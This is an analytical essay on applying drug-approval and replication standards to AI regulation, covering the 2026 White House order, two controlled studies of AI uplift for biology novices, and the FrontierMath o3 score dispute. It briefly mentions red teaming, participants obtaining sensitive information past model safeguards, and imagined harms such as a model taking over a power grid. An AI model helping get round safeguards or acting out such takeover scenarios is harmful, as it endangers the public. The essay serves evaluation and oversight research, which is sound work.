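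The FDA can pool the results of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. It is harder to say what counts as the same AI model. Developers can alter a model with little computing power through low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged, and it isn't obvious which alterations make a new product. A regulator that counts too many will have less attention for each and miss dangers, while one that counts too few will let dangerous models escape review. A second team trying to replicate a safety evaluation may also be testing a different model from the one the first team tested, in which case neither agreement nor disagreement between their results would mean much.

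Two copies of a model file can be exactly identical, unlike two batches of a drug, and a tester can confirm this in moments by comparing a short code computed from each file. But people use the model together with its instructions, filters and software tools, all of which a developer can change overnight. A replication rule would have to require developers to keep the model and all of these unchanged during the tests, and specify which later changes invalidate the result. Carpenter similarly suggests agreeing on standard evaluations for a standard set of models, then working out how to adapt the evaluations to variants. That would still not cover what customers build from a model after its release.

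Carpenter also considers the reply that AI testing is not much like a clinical trial. Much of it is red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. He compares this with the stress tests that financial regulators apply to banks, which don't need a large sample of identical products. He has reservations about the comparison, since he knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a product's release. If one red team finds an attack that works, another can usually confirm it by trying the same attack. But if the first team finds nothing, a second team that also finds nothing adds little evidence without a positive control.

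Carpenter's deepest objection concerns uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot put probabilities on them. With AI, Carpenter thinks, people may not even be able to complete the list. He illustrates the problem with a simple model from insurance, in which the total harm by time *t* is

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of incidents so far and each Y is the harm from one incident. To use the model, an insurer has to know something about how often incidents happen and also how bad they are. Drug regulators know both reasonably well for liver damage, because doctors have studied it for decades, can detect it with blood tests and know what tends to follow. For AI, suppose that two independent teams agree that a model will cause about two incidents a year, but the harm from each could be anywhere from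 1 million to 1 billion dollars. The expected harm is then somewhere between 2 million and 2 billion dollars a year, and a third team's estimate of the number of incidents will hardly narrow the range.

Carpenter's remedy is what he calls "speculative pathology". People, perhaps with the help of AI models, would describe in detail harms that have not happened yet, such as a model taking over a power grid or releasing a biological weapon, so that others could start to estimate how likely these harms are and how much damage they would do. He wants to avoid assuming that future harms can be no worse than past ones. He also warns against answering every imagined catastrophe with the strictest possible rule.

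This is partly right as an objection to replication, because repeating a test can only confirm the answer to a question that somebody thought to ask. But a second team can also draw up its own list of dangers without seeing the developer's. The overlap between the lists then gives a rough estimate of how much both teams have missed, by the same method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose each team finds 20 ways to make a model misbehave and five are on both lists. The usual estimate of the total is 20 × 20 ÷ 5 = 80. The teams have found 35 between them, so about 45 remain. The real number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. The method can't account for dangers that neither team could conceive of, but a developer couldn't make even this estimate from its own list alone.

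Risks from AI can also spread in ways that those of most drugs cannot. A drug that fails its trials goes unused, as Carpenter observes, but somebody could steal a failed model and use it. Developers might also move to countries with looser rules, and a harmful model released there could do damage everywhere. Repeating a test just before release in one country addresses neither problem, and giving the model to a second team of testers creates another opportunity for theft. The best responses are to test earlier and to bring the testers to the model. *Certified Safe* starts its checks before training because of the risk of theft, and a second team can work on the developer's premises without taking a copy away. Wrongly passing a model is also more harmful when the damage is hard to reverse, which strengthens the case for a second test wherever the rule applies.

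The last of these difficulties is that an AI developer can run an experiment on its own computers without anyone else knowing. A company testing a drug on people in the United States has to register the trial with FDA, and hospitals, funders and statisticians are also involved. Outsiders can't repeat tests they have never heard of. Carpenter suggests that regulators could begin with registration and reporting, see what evidence that produces, and add requirements as they learn. A replication rule could grow in the same way, with developers registering their tests and a regulator choosing a few for someone else to repeat.

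### The White House and the "FDA drug"

In the spring of 2026 the analogy reached the White House. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release because of cybersecurity risks, and officials began to consider how the government should handle such models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported on 5 May that an executive order might give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to see models before release but not to have the power to block them.

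The next day Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, made it sound much stronger. He said that future models that might create vulnerabilities should go through a process and be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). That evening Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote that the administration was not in the business of "picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). A week later Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that the government's AI testing centre had taken down a page about new agreements with developers after being ordered to without explanation.

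President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a call that morning from David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, who reportedly passed on the industry's worry that voluntary review would become licensing. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had also spoken to the president, according to Washington Post reporting cited in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical order. The main difference was that the period for government access had shrunk from 90 days to 30 (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

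The White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has very little in common with drug approval. It directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' ability in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days. *Trump killed his own AI order* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, describes this as a month before public release, but under the order the period ends when the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners", the organisations selected for early access. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

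Nothing in the order corresponds to Hassett's "proven safe". The benchmark measures a dangerous ability, not whether safeguards hold or whether a model behaves well when left to work alone. A high score brings a model into the programme but doesn't keep it off the market. The developer doesn't have to prove any claim, so there is none for others to replicate. In a post quoted in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), an article on the conservative media site NewsBusters, Sacks welcomed the order because, he said, it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system.

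Critics attacked the order from opposite sides. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who thought the order was voluntary in name only and that officials would use it to control much more than security. Görgen objected to the choice of regulator. The public can comment on FDA's rules, courts can review its decisions, and people outside the agency can read its evaluations, whereas intelligence agencies keep their work secret by default. Görgen was writing about the May draft, but the signed order kept the NSA's role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the most serious criticism as far as replication is concerned, which is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and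 no qualified outsider can catch mistakes.

Frazier and Rozenshtein were more sympathetic. They thought a modest voluntary process was worth its drawbacks because officials would otherwise get access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. Such case-by-case dealings continued after the order was signed. Two weeks later, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described a White House that opposed regulation in principle but shaped the industry through individual interventions without clear rules.

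Discussion has since moved to other forms of regulation. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might agree on something like FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. In late September the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an industry accord. By late October a task force under Jay Clayton was working on the government's relationship with developers. By then a campaign group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, also wanted developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The FDA idea still has prominent supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to create modern AI and who called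 for an FDA-style approval system in October (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*).

### Speed, delay, secrecy and capture

Even people who accept the comparison with drugs worry that developers release AI models too quickly for a similar approval process. Neil Chilson, the head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months, and Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that the government's testing centre has enough staff to test models at that rate. About six models would be under review at any time if each review took 90 days, and about two if it took 30. If each model also needed a second team of testers, the staff shortage would get worse.

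How long replication takes depends on the kind of test. An outside team with its equipment already set up can often repeat an automated test in days. A study with human participants can take months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. A regulator could let the developer reuse the results of such a study for a later model that is no more capable, much as the FDA accepts evidence from related drugs. But the danger is greatest when a new model is far more capable than its predecessors, and earlier results would be weak evidence about such a model, so the developer would have to wait for a new study.

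Waiting has a price. An opinion article, Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), argued that the need for officials' approval had held back promising medicines and would do the same to AI. Under a voluntary scheme a careful developer also loses time to a careless one, although that is better understood as a reason to make everyone take part. Whether a second test is worth the delay comes down to numbers that nobody has, but rough ones are instructive. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous in a particular way, the developer's test misses the danger 20% of the time, and an independent second test catches it 80% of the time. The second test then prevents a dangerous release in

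0.01 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0016

of cases, or once in 625 models. It is worth having only if the harm it would prevent is more than 625 times the cost of testing and delaying one model. Rude or mildly inaccurate answers come nowhere near that. Help with a weapon that could start a pandemic could easily exceed it. If the developer's own test is poor and misses the danger 80% of the time, the figure falls to about 156. So the argument from delay is a strong one against repeating every evaluation and a weak one against repeating the few that concern the gravest harms, especially if the second team can work at the same time as the developer.

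Those are also the evaluations that are most dangerous to share. To check whether a model can help with a biological weapon, testers need questions and correct answers that could themselves help someone build one. Criminals would also pay to learn a way around a model's safeguards. The White House dealt with this by classifying its benchmark, which keeps the material safe but prevents almost anyone from checking it. As a compromise, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and restrictions on outside work mean that they don't depend on AI developers for money. The federation accepts that this would add time and cost but considers both manageable. The centres would be less independent of the government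 than of the developers, since they already work for the agencies whose judgement they would be checking.

A regulator may also come to serve the companies it regulates. The AI Now Institute points to the movement of staff between the FDA and the drug industry, and to the fees that companies pay towards the FDA's reviews. It argues that companies gain leverage over the FDA because the agency regularly has to submit its budget to them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, by contrast, recommends mandatory industry fees to keep regulators and evaluators independent. The two positions are compatible if the law sets the fee and the companies have no say in how the regulator spends it.

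Replication gives some protection against capture, since a regulator that approves a model too readily risks embarrassment if another team publishes a different result. But the other team can be captured too. Hatheway notes that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic and computing credits from the companies it works with, and that groups without such relationships often cannot get full access. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for its next project has a reason to go easy on that developer in this one, even if its staff are honest. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure, particularly if the regulator rather than the developer chose the team.

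The evaluators would also need money and people. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks an AI regulator should have at least as much funding as regulators in other fields where safety is critical. Its British examples are the Office for Nuclear Regulation, with about £90 million a year and 700 staff, and the Civil Aviation Authority, with £140 million and more than 1,000 staff.

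## Two controlled studies of whether AI helps novices in biology

A regulator with a budget of that size could pay for something close to a clinical trial, because some claims about AI safety are about what people can do with a model. A model may answer hard questions about viruses and still be little use to an untrained person in a laboratory. METR (2026) reports that, as of early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

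In February 2026, two research teams published controlled studies of whether AI helps novices in biology. In one study, people with AI did no better on the main measure than people without it, but in the other they did several times better.

### The laboratory trial

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks in a fully equipped biology laboratory. All could use the internet, and half could also use the best large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The tasks included measuring liquids accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they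 stand in for the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the team used safe materials and kept the tasks separate so that completing them would not produce anything dangerous. Participants received goals but no instructions. The primary endpoint was completing the three central tasks.

The trial has most of the features FDA looks for in an adequate and well-controlled study. The team registered its plan before participants began, and its detailed analysis plan before learning who was in which group. An independent statistician assigned people at random, using public random numbers from a US government service so that outsiders could check the assignment. The groups were similar in age, education and experience. Participants handed in samples under secret codes, two coordinators mixed the samples from both groups, and the staff who assessed them did not know which group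 each sample came from. Most results came from instruments such as cell counters, which left little to judgement. The main analysis kept all 153 people, including the 25 who dropped out or missed more than four of the 39 sessions.

Participants inevitably knew which group they were in. Under FDA rules, an untreated control group is acceptable if the outcome is objective and the placebo effect is negligible. The outcome here was objective, but it is less certain that the placebo effect was negligible. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before random assignment, and people who then lost access to AI may have been discouraged. However, the two groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, which is somewhat reassuring.

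The choice of participants is more open to question, because they were fairly promising for novices. They had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but half were studying biological sciences, most were undergraduates, and those who took a reasoning test scored about 115 on average, compared with a norm of 100.

By drug standards, the trial's oddest feature is that it did not standardise the product. Participants chose freely among many models, and the team added GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Some participants hardly used AI, while the heaviest user got through 1.4 million tokens (fragments of words). This makes the trial realistic, since people use whatever is newest, but the result is not specific to any one model, so a developer could not cite it as a test of its own.

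The team also changed some criteria. On the second day, it added an easier standard for moving on from the first task because few people were passing. After the trial, it cut the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of the original because staff had supplied too little material for participants to reach it. The team made that change before learning who was in which group, so it could not have used the change to favour either group.

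The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, funded the trial together with Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. However, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, and staff from six AI companies helped with design and operations. The trial was still far more independent of AI developers than a pivotal drug trial usually is of the drug's maker. Its public registration was the main protection against results being suppressed.

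### What the trial found

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first percentage divided by the second, was 0.79. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

The AI group usually did a little better on individual tasks, with a higher success rate in four of the five. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it, a wider gap that meets the trial's 5% threshold for statistical significance. I would not rely on that result, because the team tested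 several outcomes without adjusting for their number, and four independent tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive.

The team also broke the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a few people can put their group ahead at many steps. In a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the research group that ran the trial, reports "a positive trend".

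After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues fitted another model that pools all five tasks. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The main result's interval has the same upper limit but measures something different.) For the three central tasks together, the model gives a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The higher estimate depends on the reasonable assumption that AI's effects on different tasks are related, which lets the many successes at growing cells inform the estimate for tasks at which almost everyone failed.

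Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Why finding no difference does not show safety

This trial would give a developer only weak evidence that AI does not help novices make viruses, because the upper limit of 2.62 means that the data are compatible with AI multiplying the completion rate by 2.6. In absolute terms, the interval runs from a completion rate 9.9 percentage points lower with AI to one 6.9 points higher.

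The interval is so wide because so few people finished. Based on pilot work, the team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) expected 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the control group's actual success rate, the trial's power, or chance of detecting an effect of a given size, was only about 36% for a doubling of the odds of success.

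A rough calculation shows how large an adequate trial would be. Suppose that 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, that AI doubles this to 13.2%, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 250.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. Such a trial would need about 500 people in all, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited.

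Even that trial would be designed the wrong way round for a safety claim, because it would start from the assumption that AI makes no difference and look for evidence against this. Someone who wants to show that a model is safe should first name the largest tolerable uplift, then show that the whole interval lies below it. With the same base rate and error rates, and if AI in truth made no difference, ruling out a doubling would take about 175 people per group, and ruling out a 50% increase would take about 700. The required trial size is unknown because nobody has said what uplift is tolerable.

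In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. If they are right, the trial's endpoint is a fairly weak surrogate for real harm, because a large effect in the laboratory would mean a much smaller increase in risk. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the trial's results. But they saw one another's forecasts at the same time, which can produce agreement without any evidence.

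### The study on computers

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used only computer-based tasks. The team came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, from multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting to coding exercises, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. People in the AI condition could use several models together, including some used in the laboratory trial.

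The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) in the two conditions. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so the ratio of the two accuracies, called the risk ratio, was roughly 3.5. The two measures differ even more when success is common. In the laboratory trial's cell-growing task, the risk ratio was 1.25, but the odds ratio works out at about 1.8. The laboratory trial's 0.79 is a risk ratio, so it is not directly comparable with 4.16.

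It is still a large effect, and it appeared in seven of the eight problem sets. The exception was a long planning exercise in virology, where people without AI scored slightly higher. The researchers suspect that AI had little to add there because they had given every participant the key scientific paper. They had also accidentally omitted part of the instructions. On one test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1%, and experts using only the internet 22.2%. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so people were probably not getting the most out of them.

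The design is much weaker than that of the laboratory trial. Ten people without a science background answered most of the questions, and the plan called for nearly 400 answers from them. That many answers from ten people carry less information than the same number from 400 people, and it is hard to generalise from so few to novices at large. The ten alternated between working with AI and without it, which has the advantage of comparing each person with themselves, but the alternation was fixed in advance, so they could know which condition came next. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds, did the long exercises and typically completed one each, in one condition. Zhang and colleagues say that they assigned this second group at random. Some participants in both groups already had experience of testing language models.

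None of these faults looks big enough to produce a threefold effect if AI made no real difference. A typical replication in the social and behavioural sciences finds less than half the original effect. If this effect shrank by half on the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for odds, the odds ratio would fall to about 2, and AI would still raise accuracy from 5% to nearly 10%.

A second finding from the study needs more caution. According to the summary, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, but this figure is the share whose written comments showed no sign of difficulty, as judged by a language model. The same procedure found complaints about models refusing requests among 22% of participants in the control condition, who had no access to models. It was evidently picking up something besides refusals, so the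 finding is very weak evidence about the safeguards.

### What to give the control group

Zhang and colleagues point out that no placebo exists for a language model. Participants who were promised AI will notice if they get a search engine and may then try less hard, while those given AI may feel they are expected to do well. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations drawn from fields with longer experience of trials, suggests giving the control group the same interface with the AI features disabled. This removes differences due to layout or convenience, but participants would still know they didn't have AI.

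Researchers could get closer to a true placebo by giving everyone a model without telling them which one. Half might receive the new model and half an older one that the public can already use. Some participants would guess which model they had, but many probably couldn't. This would resemble a drug trial against an existing medicine, and it would measure how much danger the new model adds, which matters at release. Researchers would still need an internet-only group, in case the older model was already dangerous.

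Neither study had a positive control, meaning a group that was certain to benefit. A laboratory trial could add one by giving a third group an expert human tutor. If the tutored novices also succeeded only 6% of the time, the tasks would be too hard, or the eight weeks too short, for the trial to detect any help. Hong and colleagues cannot rule this out for their central tasks. A tutored group would also help readers judge the size of AI's effect, since most people understand "half as useful as a tutor" better than a risk ratio.

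Internet-only control groups may become hard to arrange. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search results, and four members of their control group still admitted using AI tools occasionally. As AI spreads through ordinary software, a group without it will less closely resemble how people would otherwise work.

### Whether the two studies conflict

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
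|---|---|---|
| Setting | Laboratory, eight weeks | Computer, up to 13 hours per problem |
| People | 153 | 10 and 47 |
| Assignment | Random | Fixed alternation for the 10, random for the 47 |
| Main outcome | Completing three practical tasks | Accuracy of answers |
| Without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| With AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |
| Ratio (95% interval) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

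The models were largely the same, so they do not explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that AI helps much less with hands-on work than with knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, likewise suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for work in a physical laboratory. Participants may have liked YouTube because growing cells takes clean technique and a trained eye.

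That can't be the full explanation, because the AI group did comparatively well at growing cells, one of the most hands-on tasks. It did badly at assembling DNA, though much of that task consists of choosing the right pieces and materials from a list. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control group but was no more likely to ask for the correct ones. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Some of the failure in the laboratory therefore came from wrong information, even though AI was supposed to be good at providing information.

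Other differences between the studies probably contributed. The laboratory trial's control group had eight weeks to learn from its mistakes, whereas people without AI in the computer study hardly improved during a session. The computer study gave credit for each right answer, while the laboratory trial's main endpoint required success at three hard tasks, so one piece of bad advice could make a participant fail despite good advice earlier. Some participants in the computer study also had practice getting answers from models.

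The studies' results are compatible. If AI greatly improved novices' answers and raised their laboratory success by half, both studies would probably have reported roughly what they did.

### What a regulator should make of two studies

Suppose a regulator must find two confirming studies before accepting that AI gives novices no dangerous help, and it has one study that found no significant difference and one that found a large one. Counting these as one for and one against would be a mistake. Looking for a third study to break the tie would be worse, because every study too small to find an effect would count in favour of safety. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* mentions two candidates. An OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4, and an exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in the quality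 of attack plans. Including both would make the count three to one in favour of safety, even though they tested older models.

Even exact repetition would do little for a trial with so little power. Suppose that AI really does double the odds of success, and that two teams each run a trial the size of the laboratory one, with 36% power. The chances are:

- both find the effect: 0.36 × 0.36, or about 13%;
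- both miss it: 0.64 × 0.64, or about 41%;
- one finds it and the other misses it: 2 × 0.36 × 0.64, or about 46%.

A regulator that cleared the model after two null results would be wrong 41% of the time. One that required two positive results before acting would act only 13% of the time. The most likely outcome is that the two trials would seem to conflict, even though they tested the same thing. The regulator would do better to combine the data from both trials into one estimate and check how large an effect remains plausible.

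*Principles and Guidelines* distinguishes three things that people tend to call replication. Reproducing a result means running the same analysis on the same data. Testing its robustness means analysing the same data in other reasonable ways. Replicating it means asking the same question with new data. Hong and colleagues have published their code, which is a step towards making their result reproducible. Rodriguez and colleagues used records from the same trial to ask a new question, why the models had not helped more. Zhang and colleagues collected new data to answer a different question, so their study does not replicate the laboratory trial and could not have refuted it.

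Studies with different designs can corroborate a claim, as in FDA's approach to drug trials, but only if they both bear on it. A trial showing that a drug lowers blood sugar and another showing that it doesn't prevent heart attacks don't corroborate each other, though a doctor would want to know both results. The regulator therefore has to write down the claim before counting studies. Neither claim here has been confirmed, since the evidence that AI helps novices answer biology questions is one study with a large effect but a weak design, and the evidence that it doesn't help them with laboratory work is one well-designed trial that was too small to establish this. If the developer has to prove that its AI gives no dangerous help, as a drug company has to prove safety, this evidence is not enough.

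The two studies were not wholly independent either. Hong and colleagues thank three of Zhang's co-authors from SecureBio for help with their trial, and one of the three also sat on the trial's panel that decided who had attended enough sessions. Drug law would allow this. The overlap matters mainly for the choice of tasks, because two studies may leave out the same skills if the same few specialists decide which skills count as dangerous.

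### Statistical tests or close description

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers running trials of AI register their plans, fix the version of the model, track who actually used AI, and keep graders from knowing who had access to it. It also recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005 before anyone claims a new effect of AI, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. These recommendations still need expert review and pilot testing, as the document acknowledges.

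The 0.005 threshold makes sense for a claim that AI makes office workers more productive, but it is poorly suited to testing for a dangerous ability, because a stricter test for uplift makes a false pass more likely. In the illustration above, moving from 0.05 to 0.005 on a one-sided test raises the required number of participants from about 250 to about 470 per group. At 0.005, a trial the size of the laboratory one would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of detecting a doubling. The guidelines also advise considering equivalence tests, which start from a stated margin and are a much better choice for safety claims.

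Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico have argued that significance tests are the wrong tool. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten of the laboratory's employees, none with experience of this work, to carry out a routine three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model, to which OpenAI provided access. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it finished. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without, and chemical tests confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least as large as the one observed would arise about 26% of the time. With five people per group, the groups would have had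 to differ by four people for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

Romero-Severson and colleagues do not regard this as a failure. They argue that hypothesis testing does not make sense here, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where people go wrong and how they use the model. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT with video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A table of successes and failures would not show this error, which suggests a practical safeguard of having models refuse to give instructions for particular laboratory machines.

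The argument from variability is unconvincing, because patients also vary enormously and drug trials deal with this by randomising enough of them. Their point about cost is stronger, since nobody can run a trial of several months for every new model. They suggest running a few large studies to find out where AI helps, then building automated tests of those points that anyone can apply to later models. They also say that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies. That was fair in 2025, but a rule modelled on drug approval would require one, along with an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong.

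They also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because otherwise AI has no room to help. The drawback, as the laboratory trial shows, is that low success rates require larger samples. Detecting a doubling takes about 250 people per group when 6.6% succeed unaided, but about 31 when 30% do. A very hard task is therefore suitable only for detecting very large effects. Their other recommendation, to split the procedure into parts and let people attempt each one even after failing the previous one, avoids much of this problem.

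The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is the best example of description and testing working well together. In the trial, AI made little measurable difference to completion, and the transcripts suggested part of the reason. Transcripts could serve as confirmatory evidence alongside a single trial of AI.

### Results that expire

They could also show when a result has gone out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than the ones in the trial, and recommended the right materials where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. A trial today might therefore find more uplift, although novices' lack of hands-on skill could still limit how much better advice helps them.

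No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the best evidence from human trials concerns models that developers have since replaced several times. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. A positive result is more likely to hold for later models than a null one, because a more capable model is unlikely to help less. A regulator could reasonably accept evidence of danger until someone overturns it, but set an expiry date for evidence of safety. It could then commission a large laboratory trial every year or two and use automated tests in between to judge whether a new model is different enough to need another trial.

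## Outsiders rerunning developers' tests

An automated test is a program that sends a model questions or tasks and grades the answers. Anyone with access to the model can repeat it. Outsiders often do, but they seldom repeat exactly what the developer did, so when the results differ it is hard to tell why. But exact repeats tend to agree with the original even when the original is wrong.

### OpenAI's o3 and the FrontierMath benchmark

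A much-discussed disagreement from 2025 was about mathematical ability, not safety. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished problems that Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, developed with expert mathematicians. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%, when other leading models scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). Epoch ran its own test once o3 was on sale and published a score of about 10% on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

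The two tests used different versions of both the model and the benchmark. OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of o3. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said the company had since made the model cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different reasoning benchmark, also found that the released o3 did significantly worse than the preview (The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*). Epoch had updated its set of problems between the tests. OpenAI may also have allowed the model more computation or given it a better scaffold (the tools and instructions that surround a model while it works). Epoch offered these reasons for a similar gap in the scores of a smaller model, o3-mini, and added, "We lack full insight into their methods" (quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*).

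Because so many things changed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed to the 15-point gap. The gap does show that the announced score poorly described the product customers later got, which is the problem FDA's rule about standardised drugs is meant to prevent. The gap is not evidence that OpenAI misreported its result.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at its core, and has the solutions to all but 50. Epoch was free to test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.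 In a comment on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, he also described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the material. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician would not vouch for OpenAI's score until Epoch had tested the model on the problems whose solutions were withheld from OpenAI.

A drug company pays for its trials too, but it cannot get the patients' outcomes before the trial starts. Withholding the solutions to 50 problems is a sensible protection, though so few problems can reveal only a large discrepancy. If a model solved 25% of the problems whose solutions its developer held and 10% of the withheld ones, 50 problems would probably be enough to show the difference, but they would usually miss a gap of 5 percentage points.

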